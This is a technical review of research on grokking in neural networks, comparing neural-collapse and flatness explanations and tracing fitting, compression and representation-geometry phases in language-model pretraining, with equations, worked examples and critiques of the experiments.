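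## Clustering of classes as a common cause, and the case for flatness instead

De Mello Koch and Ghosh inferred a shared process from curves that turned at similar times. Sakamoto and Sato instead try to derive both grokking and the loss of input information from one quantity, the spread of each class's representations. The idea builds on the earlier finding that the compression measured in the 2017 networks largely reflected clustering. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They argue that networks can generalise without tight clusters but need flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

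### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets, and kept training after the networks had fitted almost every image. They examined the last representation, which the final layer turns into a score for each class. Four changes tended to occur together:

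- The representations of the training images in each class converged to their mean.
- The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and as far apart as possible. Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes any two are about 96° apart.
- The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's decisions came down to choosing the nearest class mean.

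Test accuracy improved over the same period, which made neural collapse a natural candidate for explaining late generalisation.

Sakamoto and Sato concentrate on the first of these changes, which they track with the rescaled within-class variance

$$V_c=\mathbb E\big[\lVert \tilde g(X)-\mu_c\rVert^2\big],\qquad \tilde g(x)=\frac{g(x)}{B},$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest representation $g(x)$ and $\mu_c$ is the mean of the rescaled representations in class $c$. The average covers every input the class could contain, including those the network has never seen, so this is the population variance. Neural collapse concerns the training variance, which covers only the training examples.

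### What tighter clusters guarantee

A small population variance limits the test error. Let $m_{ck}$ be the distance from the mean of class $c$ to the final layer's boundary with class $k$, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. If $p_c$ is the share of inputs that belong to class $c$, then

$$P(\text{error})\le\sum_c p_c\sum_{k\ne c}\frac{1}{1+m_{ck}^2/V_c}.$$

Take two classes whose means each lie 0.5 from the boundary. With a variance of 0.25, the bound is 0.5, no better than guessing. With a variance of 0.01, it is about 0.04, because few examples can then be far enough from their mean to cross the boundary. With ten classes, an example can cross any of nine boundaries, so the same variances give bounds of 4.5 and 0.35.

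A network can have a high bound and still make few errors, because the variance measures spread in every direction and only spread towards a boundary causes errors. For example, a class stretched out parallel to its boundaries can have a large variance and no errors.

The same variance also limits how much a layer can know about the input beyond its label. To keep the information finite, Sakamoto and Sato add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the length of the longest representation. The surplus information is then at most

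$$I(Z;X\mid Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E[V_Y],$$

where $Z$ is the noisy representation. The result is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. With $\sigma=0.1$, a variance of 0.25 gives a limit of 18 bits and a variance of 0.01 gives 0.7 bits. In the 2017 task, with its 12-bit inputs and one-bit labels, a layer could hold at most about 11 bits of surplus information. A limit of 18 bits would therefore be uninformative there, while a limit of 0.7 bits would mean that almost all the surplus had gone.

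These limits depend on a noise level that the researcher chooses, and making the noise ten times weaker raises them a hundredfold.

### From training examples to unseen ones

Both bounds concern the population variance, but training acts on the training examples. Sakamoto and Sato therefore prove that the population variance and the variance over the training examples differ by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the class. This amount also depends on the size and shape of the weight matrices.

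The limit is too loose to help in the main experiment, which has about 100 training images per class. It comes to about 1.2 even with the smallest possible values for the factors that depend on the weights and with the unspecified constant set to 1. The rescaled variance cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about unseen images in that experiment.

The most important gap in the argument is that a network can have zero training variance and still get unseen examples wrong. In the table of sums modulo 5, for example, a memorising network could map all the known sums with the same answer to a single point, but place the unseen sum 0 + 2 in the cluster for 4. Han and colleagues note that such networks are easy to construct for discrete data.

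The population variance of the sums equal to 2 would be large in this network because one of them is in the wrong cluster, and it would fall once the network placed that sum correctly. A fall in population variance is therefore close to a description of generalisation. The theory can explain grokking only if the collapse of the training examples also brings the unseen ones into the correct clusters.

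### Why the clusters may tighten late

The last theorem concerns timing. For a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the time scales for fitting and for collapse are

$$\tau_{\text{fit}}\sim\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_1},\qquad \tau_{\text{collapse}}\sim\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the target for the training loss and $\varepsilon_2$ limits the remaining imbalance between the last two layers' weights. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.01 and both thresholds at 0.01, the two times are about 4,600 and 460,000 steps, up to constants.

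The mechanism resembles the drift in the two-weight network, where weight decay slowly evened out $a$ and $b$. Suppose a representation has two coordinates and the final layer uses only one of them. Once the network fits its data, examples of the same class have the same value on the used coordinate but may differ on the other. The unused coordinate does not affect the loss, so weight decay gradually shrinks the weights that produce it to zero. More generally, weight decay balances the last two layers until the final layer responds to every direction in which the representations vary. Any differences within a class would then show up in the output, but the output already matches the labels, so no such differences can remain.

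Like the other theories with two time scales, this one explains why weak weight decay can produce a long delay. But Sakamoto and Sato's theorem gives only times by which fitting and collapse are guaranteed. It does not rule out a much earlier collapse, so it allows for a delay without proving that one must occur. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a related delay, in which the network's output keeps varying within small regions of input space after the training loss is low.

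It also assumes squared error, full-batch gradient descent and suitable starting weights. The first hidden layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and no later layer may be wider than the one before it. The last hidden layer must be linear, and the others need a smooth activation function whose slope never reaches zero, which excludes the ReLU. Sakamoto and Sato argue that other known conditions could replace several of these assumptions, and that the collapse stage does not need them once the network has fitted its data.

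### Handwritten digits and other tests

For their main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato adapted a set-up from *Omnigrok*. They trained a four-layer ReLU network on 1,000 handwritten digits for 300,000 steps, with starting weights eight times their usual size. They tried several strengths of weight decay and averaged the results over five random starts.

In a run with weight decay of 0.01, they plotted how far images of 0 and 1 lay from the boundary between those classes. When the network had fitted its training images, the means of the unseen images had shifted towards the correct sides, but the unseen images were so spread out that many lay on the wrong side of the boundary. By step 100,000, the training images in each class had collapsed almost to a point, the unseen images had drawn together, and test accuracy was 88%. The learning rate and weight decay were the same as in the example above,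 so the formula again gives 460,000 steps, but the collapse came well before that.

At every strength of weight decay, the training variance fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted its data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Estimates of the surplus information also fell, though in the runs with the strongest weight decay they fell slightly after the variance did. Some of these estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value, so only their trend is informative.

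These results fit the theory, but Sakamoto and Sato changed weight decay rather than the variance itself, and weight decay could affect clustering and generalisation separately. The network also fell outside the timing theorem's assumptions, since it used ReLU and had only 200 neurons in its first hidden layer for 1,000 images. Chou and colleagues argue that late improvement in the original version of this set-up is a recovery from early damage.

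The pattern held for a second image dataset, of clothing, but other networks did not grok:

- **Convolutional network.** The digit representations were already tightly clustered when the network fitted its data, and test accuracy rose at the same time. This supports the link between clustering and accuracy, and shows that collapse need not come late.
- **Vision transformer.** Test accuracy and rescaled variance followed different courses. Accuracy instead tracked the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them, so the separation of the class means mattered as well.
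- **Text classifiers.** The variance peaked as the networks fitted their data and then fell. On two of three datasets, test accuracy rose gradually during the fall.

Sakamoto and Sato exclude modular arithmetic, arguing that its answers are ordered, which makes it closer to regression than to classification. This argument is hard to accept because the standard grokking networks treat each possible answer as an arbitrary class, and the bound on test error applies whether or not the classes have an order. Their explanation is therefore untested on the task researchers have used most to study grokking.

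### Relative flatness

Flatness is usually measured by the curvature of the loss, but rescaling a network can change the curvature without changing the network's outputs. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proposed a measure that corrects for this by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Suppose a final layer multiplies a feature $\phi$ by a weight $w$. Halving $\phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves the output unchanged. The curvature with respect to $w$ falls by a factor of four, but $w^2$ rises by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

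For a whole layer, relative flatness is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{Tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is the list of weights for class $s$ and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights for classes $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. Han and colleagues used an upper bound that is easier to compute:

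$$\lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2\Big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big),$$

averaged over the training examples. Here $W$ contains the final layer's weights, $\phi$ is the representation it receives and $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$.

The last factor measures uncertainty. With ten classes, it is 0.9 when all of them are equally likely, about 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99, and about 0.0002 when that probability is 0.9999. A network can therefore become flatter by this measure just by growing more confident, as long as its weights do not grow too fast.

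Flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation either. The theory also requires that small changes to the features leave the correct label unchanged, and that the training examples are representative of unseen ones. Han and colleagues found that an estimate of representativeness improved when test accuracy began to rise, so the second condition may not hold while a network is still memorising.

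### Generalising without tight clusters

Han and colleagues first compared the timing of clustering and flatness in modular arithmetic. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the possible input pairs for a million steps, with weight decay of 1.0 and three random starts. Their clustering score divides the spread within each pair of classes by the squared distance between their means. This score began to fall during memorisation and dropped sharply when the network generalised. Relative flatness stayed high until about the start of generalisation and then dropped sharply.

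They then tried to stop clusters from forming. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and subtracted 0.001 times the clustering score from the loss, which rewarded the network for spreading out each class and moving the class means closer together. After a brief drop, the score rose throughout training, meaning that the classes became less clustered. Validation accuracy was about 78%, the same as without the penalty, and relative flatness was also unaffected.

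This is direct evidence that a network can generalise without tight clusters on its training data, but it comes from a narrow range of settings. A penalty ten times stronger made training collapse, and one ten times weaker had almost no effect. When Han and colleagues trained a slightly different network with altered copies of the training images added, accuracy rose to 94% and the penalty no longer increased the clustering score. This network also normally generalises without a long delay, so the experiment does not test whether grokking needs clustering.

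### How far the two accounts conflict

Sakamoto and Sato prove that tight, well-separated clusters of unseen examples are sufficient for low test error, but Han and colleagues show that tight clusters of training examples are not necessary for it. These results are compatible because a spread-out class causes no errors unless it crosses a decision boundary.

The disagreement over timing may come from the different measures used. Suppose the longest representation has length 10 and two classes each have variance 1. If their means move from 2 apart to 10 apart, that pair's contribution to the clustering score falls from 0.25 to 0.01. The rescaled variance stays at 0.01 because the spread within the classes has not changed. Sakamoto and Sato explain the score's early fall in modular arithmetic by saying that fitting the data pushes the class means apart, while the variance itself may fall only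 later.

That is plausible, but neither paper reports the rescaled variance in modular arithmetic. The vision transformer also complicates the reply, because the measure that tracked its test accuracy was the ratio that includes the distance between classes. The reply addresses only the timing, not the classifier that generalised while its clustering score rose. That experiment is also inconclusive, because the angles between its class means moved far from even spacing, so some of the rise in the score could reflect the position of the means instead of the variance.

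Han and colleagues also prove a connection between the two properties. Suppose that a network with $k$ classes has fully collapsed, that its class means lie at a distance $M$ from their centre, and that its final weights are $s$ times the centred class means. For large $s$, relative flatness is then at most about

$$s^2k^3M^4e^{-sM^2k/(k-1)}.$$

With ten classes and $M=1$, the limit is about 1.5 at $s=10$ and 0.00009 at $s=20$. They conclude that collapse can make a network flat, but that networks can also become flat without it.

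But collapse can be perfect while $s$ is small and the loss is still sharp. The loss becomes flat only if training goes on to increase $s$, which lowers the cross-entropy. Training could also increase $s$ in the memorising network that puts 0 + 2 in the wrong cluster. That network would then be collapsed and flat on its training data but still get the unseen sum wrong.

### Forcing networks away from flat solutions

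To test whether flatness is necessary, Han and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the relative flatness measure from the loss, so that training favoured sharp solutions. They did this with two image classifiers and two language models fine-tuned to rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. To keep training stable, they fixed the length of each representation at 1 and capped the norm of the final weights. All four networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly.

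| Network and dataset | Validation accuracy without penalty | With penalty | Flatness measure with penalty | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42–43% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, film reviews | 44% | 38% | Above 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, film reviews | 45% | 37% | Above 600 | 720 |

When Han and colleagues removed the penalty partway through training, accuracy rose to about the usual level. The flatness measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9 in the CIFAR-10 network and from 22,213 to 313 in the vision transformer. They describe this as inducing delayed generalisation in networks that do not normally grok.

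The last column of the table, which follows from the limits they imposed, suggests another reading. In the CIFAR-10 network, for example, the weight norm could not exceed 50 and the uncertainty factor could not exceed 0.9, which gives a ceiling of $50^2\times0.9=2{,}250$. To get so close to it, the network had to spread its probabilities almost evenly over the ten classes, at least in the softened form that the penalty uses. It ranked the right answers first on the training images but had little confidence in them. A memorising network in a grokking experiment is usually very confident by that stage, so the penalty may have kept the CIFAR-10 network from finishing the fitting phase.

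The recovery has other possible causes. When Han and colleagues removed the penalty from the CIFAR-10 network, they also raised the learning rate tenfold, introduced weight decay and stopped fixing the length of the representations. Any of these changes could have helped the network generalise.

Some of their own runs are also evidence against flatness being necessary for generalisation. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 network's flatness measure stayed high, indicating sharpness, but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a lower cap on the weights, the network reached about 75%, although its measure also stayed high for that cap. Even when its accuracy was 60%, the network did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. Sharpness in this sense may reduce accuracy without preventing generalisation.

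### Later tests of the flatness claim

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026), Opazo identified a flaw in the formula that Han and colleagues had used as a penalty. Adding the same list of numbers to the final weights of every class shifts all the scores equally, which changes the formula's value but not the probabilities. For example, if two classes have weights of 1 and −1, the squared norm is 2. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, with a squared norm of 202. The exact relative flatness does not have this problem.

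A network can therefore increase the reward without moving to a sharper solution. In Opazo's image classifiers, this shared part of the weights grew out of control within four epochs when nothing limited it. This part was small in normally trained classifiers, so the flaw matters much more when researchers use the formula as a training objective than when they only use it to monitor a network.

When Opazo repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalised networks were on average 10.6 percentage points behind the others, and gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the penalty and changed the optimiser settings. But they did not consistently memorise first and generalise later. Three of the five runs memorised without falling at least ten points behind, and the other two fell that far behind without memorising. In modular addition, no run showed the required delay of 3,000 steps, but three had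 not generalised when training ended at step 100,000. Opazo leaves open whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

A month later, *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) tested the opposite intervention, encouraging flat solutions. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then updates the original weights using the gradient at that point. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, with and without SAM and weight decay, and counted a network as having generalised when its training and test accuracy both exceeded 99%.

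None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, while 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did. Harwani also computed the flatness measure of Han and colleagues. For one-layer networks adding modulo 97, the averages at the end of training were:

| Training | Runs that generalised | Flatness measure (low means flat) |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 27 |
| SAM alone, radius 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 0.06 |
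| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 15 |
| SAM with weight decay, radius 1 | 5 of 5 | 741 |

The flattest networks memorised, while the sharpest generalised. Han and colleagues claim only that flatness is necessary for generalisation, so flat networks that fail to generalise do not contradict them. The networks that generalised with a score of 741 are a more serious problem, although the theory sets no threshold above which a network counts as sharp. Harwani points out that such comparisons are also unreliable because the measure depends on the network's confidence. Without weight decay, a memorising network can keep becoming more confident, which lowers its score.

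A small model shows how flatness can fail to distinguish the two kinds of solution. The task is to multiply the first two of ten inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. Harwani constructed one network that devotes a neuron to each training example, and another that needs only four neurons, one for each combination of the two relevant inputs. With 50 training examples and the same scale for both networks, the total curvature of the loss is 12 in each, but the squared norm is 4,600 for the first network and 16 for the second. Weight decay would therefore favour the second network, which implements the rule.

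SAM did speed up grokking when combined with weight decay. In the best case, networks generalised in about a quarter as many epochs, though each SAM step requires two gradient calculations instead of one. Harwani attributes the speedup to SAM making memorising solutions unstable once weight decay has reduced the norm. But the measurements do not clearly support a role for flatness. In that best case, networks trained with SAM and weight decay ended up sharper by all three measures than those trained with weight decay alone. They could still have passed through flatter regions earlier, but the study reports these measures only for the end of training.

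## Fitting and compression phases in the training of language models

Grokking experiments usually train a network on the same small set of examples hundreds or thousands of times, until it fits them exactly. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model instead learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and it sees most passages about once. Its loss never reaches zero, because text is not fully predictable. If four tokens were equally likely to come next, even a perfect model would have a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, on that prediction.

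"After fitting" therefore has no precise meaning. The difference between training and test data is also blurred, since a model's loss on a passage it has not yet trained on is a kind of test loss. Researchers instead look for the point where the loss levels off, or where the model has memorised particular word sequences.

An artificial language makes it easier to distinguish memorisation from generalisation. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) measures how many bits a model needs to encode strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of 60. Uniform guessing takes 35.4 bits per string. The grammar allows two million strings, so a model that has learned only the grammar needs 20.9 bits. If a training string takes fewer bits than that, the model must have memorised something about it. Nobody can calculate such a baseline for English, so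 studies of real language models rely on rougher signs of memorisation.

### Collapse, expansion and consolidation

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the last layer's representation of each passage's final token, which the model uses to predict the next token.

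They then calculated how much these representations varied along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and summarised the result with two measures. RankMe is the effective rank, calculated from variances instead of singular values. αReQ describes how steeply the variances decline from largest to smallest, assuming that the $i$-th largest is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The tenth largest variance is then a tenth of the largest when $\alpha$ is 1, and a hundredth when $\alpha$ is 2. If there were only four directions, these exponents would correspond to effective ranks of about 3.5 and 2.4.

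The loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry of the representations went through three phases. While the learning rate was still rising to its peak, the representations collapsed onto a few directions. At step 1,000, the larger OLMo-2 model continued a sentence about a ship by repeating the word "dark" over and over. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, and later fell as the variance concentrated in the leading directions. Late in training, the larger model's representations expanded and consolidated further, so the sequence need not end after three phases.

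To find out what the models learned in each phase, Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared the Pythia models with a lookup method. This method finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token from what followed that run. About 72% of these runs were at most four tokens long. The models' agreement with the lookup method rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

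Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the expansion and the consolidation. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose suddenly and mostly during the consolidation. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe this rise as grokking, but the models had not fitted their training data beforehand. Scoring answers as right or wrong can also make gradual progress look sudden.

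The rise and fall in effective rank resembles the complexity curve that DeMoss and colleagues measured in small transformers, but the cause may be different. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a simple linear model trained with cross-entropy. The model first separated the common tokens and became more confident about them, which raised the effective rank. It learned the rare tokens later, when it had no spare dimensions, so it placed them along directions it already used. The strongest of these directions grew fastest, and the effective rank fell.

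Consolidation required some tokens to be more common than others and the representation to have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When the researchers removed either condition, the representations only expanded. This model consolidates while it is still learning to predict rare tokens, so consolidation here is part of fitting, unlike the slow drift among solutions that already fit the data.

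### Removing the leading directions

If consolidation helps by gathering useful information into the leading directions, removing those directions should hurt. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on SciQ, where guessing among the four options gives 25%:

| Model | Unchanged | Ten leading directions removed | Only those ten kept | Only the leading 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
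| OLMo-2, 7 billion weights | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The models could still answer the questions without their ten strongest directions, but not with those ten alone. Much of the information they needed was in directions with little variance. This makes it harder to interpret a falling effective rank as the removal of useless detail. However, the test did not cover TriviaQA, where most of the improvement came during consolidation.

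SciQ accuracy also correlated with effective rank across each model's checkpoints, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily over a training run will correlate. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

### Fine-tuning expands, reinforcement learning contracts

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful. Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed an 8-billion-weight Tülu model through three stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation, it learned to favour responses people had preferred over ones they had rejected. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. The effective rank rose throughout the first two stages and fell throughout the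 third.

They link the rise during fine-tuning to poorer robustness. When they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the smaller OLMo-2 model on one set of conversations, later checkpoints did better on similar conversations but worse on a different set. The later checkpoints had higher effective ranks, but they had also had more pretraining, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank.

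Reinforcement learning also made the model less successful when it was allowed many attempts at a problem. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the model solved more after 2,400 steps of this training than before it when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when allowed 256. Many attempts favour a model that occasionally tries something unusual, because a method that works 1% of the time has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. The fall in effective rank thus accompanied more reliable answers and a narrower range of attempted solutions.

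### The information plane at larger scale

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, returned to the information plane with OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They scaled every representation to the same length and compared its direction with a set of random reference directions. They then divided each representation among the reference directions, giving larger shares to closer ones. The entropy of the average shares measures how widely the representations spread. Subtracting the average spread among representations of the same token estimates the mutual information between representations and tokens.

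In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token rose first. As the loss began to level off, information about the current token fell, while information about the next token held steady. The largest model showed a similar pattern. The smallest completed the first phase but then changed without a consistent direction and didn't compress much.

That last result conflicts with the geometry study, which found consolidation in models with 1 billion weights or fewer. Unlike the other measure, RankMe ignores which token each representation belongs to, so whether a small language model is found to compress depends on which measure the researcher uses.

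The method is a softer version of the 2017 binning, so here too a fall in the measured value may only reflect clustering. Conklin and colleagues say that they compute a value that allows comparisons on a fixed sample of text, not an estimate of the true entropy.

Conklin and colleagues' results fit the theory less well for longer stretches of text. With three or four tokens of context, information about the following text, which a network should keep according to the theory, fell along with information about the preceding text. They suggest that long stretches before and after a given point are too alike for a model to compress one without the other.

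They also conclude that the models approach optimal compression, by which they mean that the ratio of output information to input information approaches 1. This standard is looser than the true bottleneck curve. It also assumes that a representation depends only on the labelled input, but a language model's representations depend on all the preceding text.

Across 47 finished models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Input information alone had a correlation of −0.38. Information in the representations about which of two responses people preferred had a stronger correlation, at 0.76. What a model retained therefore predicted its performance better than how much it had discarded, although the models also differed in their data and training methods.

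### A cycle instead of a single switch

Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, proposes that language models alternate between memorising and compressing throughout pretraining. Yu measures the entropy of a layer by collecting the representations of many tokens as the rows of a matrix $R$ and computing

$$S_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\Big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}\Big)^{\alpha},$$

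where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $RR^\top$. This $\alpha$ is a setting of the entropy formula and has nothing to do with αReQ. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the result becomes the logarithm of an effective rank.

Yu trained a 12-layer model on 0.73 billion tokens of web text, using only the ordinary prediction loss. At each step, Yu compared the gradient of that loss with the gradient of the entropy. If the two point in similar directions, a step that improves prediction also lowers the entropy, which Yu counts as compression. If they point in opposite directions, the step raises the entropy, which Yu counts as memorisation.

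The alignment switched repeatedly between positive and negative, while the entropy declined overall. A model in such a cycle would keep returning to memorisation as it trained on new text, rather than changing once from fitting to compressing. This seems plausible when the training text is always new.

However, the evidence for a cycle is weak. The switches were irregular, with no strong rhythm in any layer. The alignment between two unrelated, noisy gradients would also fluctuate around zero, and Yu reports no comparison with an unrelated direction.

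Yu then built the alternation into a training method called Gated Phase Transition. The method minimises only the prediction loss until that loss stops improving for a set number of steps, then minimises a weighted sum of the loss and the entropy. It returns to the prediction loss alone when the entropy stops falling, or earlier if prediction worsens too much. Yu found that applying the entropy penalty throughout training often made the representations collapse and harmed prediction.

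On web text, the method reduced validation loss from 3.31 to 3.15, so the model gave the correct token about 17% more probability on average. Entropy in the eight layers with the penalty was on average 70.5% lower than in an ordinary model. This is better evidence than a correlation, because Yu changed the training objective. But it comes from one small model, and without a comparison with other regularisers it does not show that lower entropy caused the improvement.

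In a second experiment, Yu trained a model to multiply numbers of one to three digits and tested it on numbers of four to six. The test loss fell from 4.33 to 2.82, which Yu presents as a 35% improvement in generalisation. But guessing evenly among the ten digits would give a lower loss, about 2.30 per digit, so the model had become less confident in its wrong answers without learning to multiply longer numbers. Yu reports that results on the longer numbers varied between runs.

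### Different skills, different delays

A language model learns many skills at once, and each might have its own delay between fitting and generalizing. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such delays in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer contains many small subnetworks and sends each token to only a few of them.

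Li, Fan and Zhou counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then compared groups of memorised passages with related benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry. Benchmark accuracy improved after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for groups that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking.

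They also found a form of simplification. The experts that process a passage form a pathway through the layers, and the distance between two pathways is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. For example, a pathway through experts 3, 1 and 5 is a distance of 1 from a pathway through experts 3, 2 and 5. Pathways became less alike as the model memorised passages and more alike afterwards, except in the final layer, where they continued to diverge. The average distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, but these correlations were based on at most ten checkpoints.

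The term "memorised" is doubtful here because, as Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge, a model can have a low loss on a passage it has not yet read, which is already generalisation. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that the study fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delays may not come from pretraining alone.

Muckatira and colleagues instead trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They separated pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose phrase did not.

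On five kinds of grammatical contrast, the 60-million-weight models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on phrases they had seen in training than on phrases they had not. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such long delays. However, phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier even without memorisation. The researchers also dropped a sixth contrast that showed no delay.

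During the delay, the number of bits the models needed to encode the unseen phrases fell sharply. This number is the prediction loss on those phrases, so its fall shows that the models were generalising, not that they were becoming simpler. For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues also subtracted the representation of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one. The effective rank of these differences, a geometric measure, rose instead of falling, and was higher after generalisation for all five contrasts. The runs were so short that this rise may be part of an early expansion phase.

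### What carries over from small networks

Many language models also show a rise and later fall in complexity, at least by some measures, but fitting and compression do not happen in a clear order. In Mehendale and Chopra's small transformers, memorisation was complete thousands of steps before test accuracy rose. During pretraining, by contrast, a language model is still learning rare words and new skills while its representations consolidate.

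The long delay returns when language models are trained more like small networks, with many passes over a small dataset. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on questions that require combining facts, such as whether two places are in the same country. They used strong weight decay and up to about 300,000 steps, which at their batch size is roughly 17,000 passes through a set of 9,000 facts and questions.

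The original data contained about one combined fact for every two basic ones, and the model did not grok. The researchers then used a language model to generate more examples, which raised the ratio to eight combined facts for each basic one. With the added examples, accuracy on comparisons between facts the model had never used in reasoning rose late in training and reached 96%, compared with 59% with the original data. This resembles the data threshold in modular arithmetic, although here the mix of examples mattered as well as their number.

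The effect did not extend to questions that chain facts together, such as finding the nationality of someone's spouse. With 6.25 combined facts for each basic one, the model reached 93% on new combinations of facts it had already used in reasoning, but only 7% on combinations of facts it had not used that way. Abramov and colleagues did not track simplicity, so their experiment does not show whether the model simplified before it learned to compare unfamiliar facts, or whether it also simplified on the chained questions.

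## Experiments on whether simplification causes generalisation

To test whether simplicity causes generalisation, researchers have to change how simple a network is without changing anything else. This is easier in a small network than in a language model, and several researchers tried it in 2026. Two of their results look contradictory. In July, Kazanskii reported in *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) that penalising extra dimensions in a network's activations made it grok up to 52 times sooner. In October, Mehendale and Chopra reported that forcing weight matrices to have a low rank did not make grokking happen sooner and often prevented it.

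### Rank falls while test accuracy rises

Mehendale and Chopra trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the addition table. With the standard weight decay, 29 of 30 runs grokked within 25,000 steps. The researchers mainly tracked the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's MLP block, a layer of 512 neurons.

The effective rank fell twice. It first fell to about 60% of its starting value as weight decay erased the random starting weights, which are spread over every direction. This happened whether or not the network later grokked, so Mehendale and Chopra counted only what happened after step 4,000. The second fall was steepest about 900 steps after the network reached 95% test accuracy.

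The timing of this second fall tracked the onset almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99, although the onsets were up to 14,500 steps apart. Every network had finished memorising by step 250, so memorisation did not determine when the fall happened.

On average, the second fall in rank started about 1,900 steps before the 95% threshold, when test accuracy was around 34%. Test accuracy had passed 10% by then in 28 of the 29 runs, whereas guessing would give 1%. That count is slightly too high, because in three runs a brief early fluctuation had taken accuracy past 10% at step 500. The rank therefore fell while the network was learning to generalise, and whether it fell "before" or "after" grokking depends on which point in the rise of test accuracy is taken as the onset of grokking.

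Seven networks memorised the training data but never grokked. Their effective rank fell by 15% to 23% after step 4,000, compared with 60% in the networks that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which could explain a smaller fall. A comparison at step 12,500 avoids this problem because it covers only networks with the same weight decay. In the 20 that had already grokked, an average of 32 directions accounted for 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values. The average was 72 directions in the nine that grokked later, and the figure was 86 in the one that never grokked.

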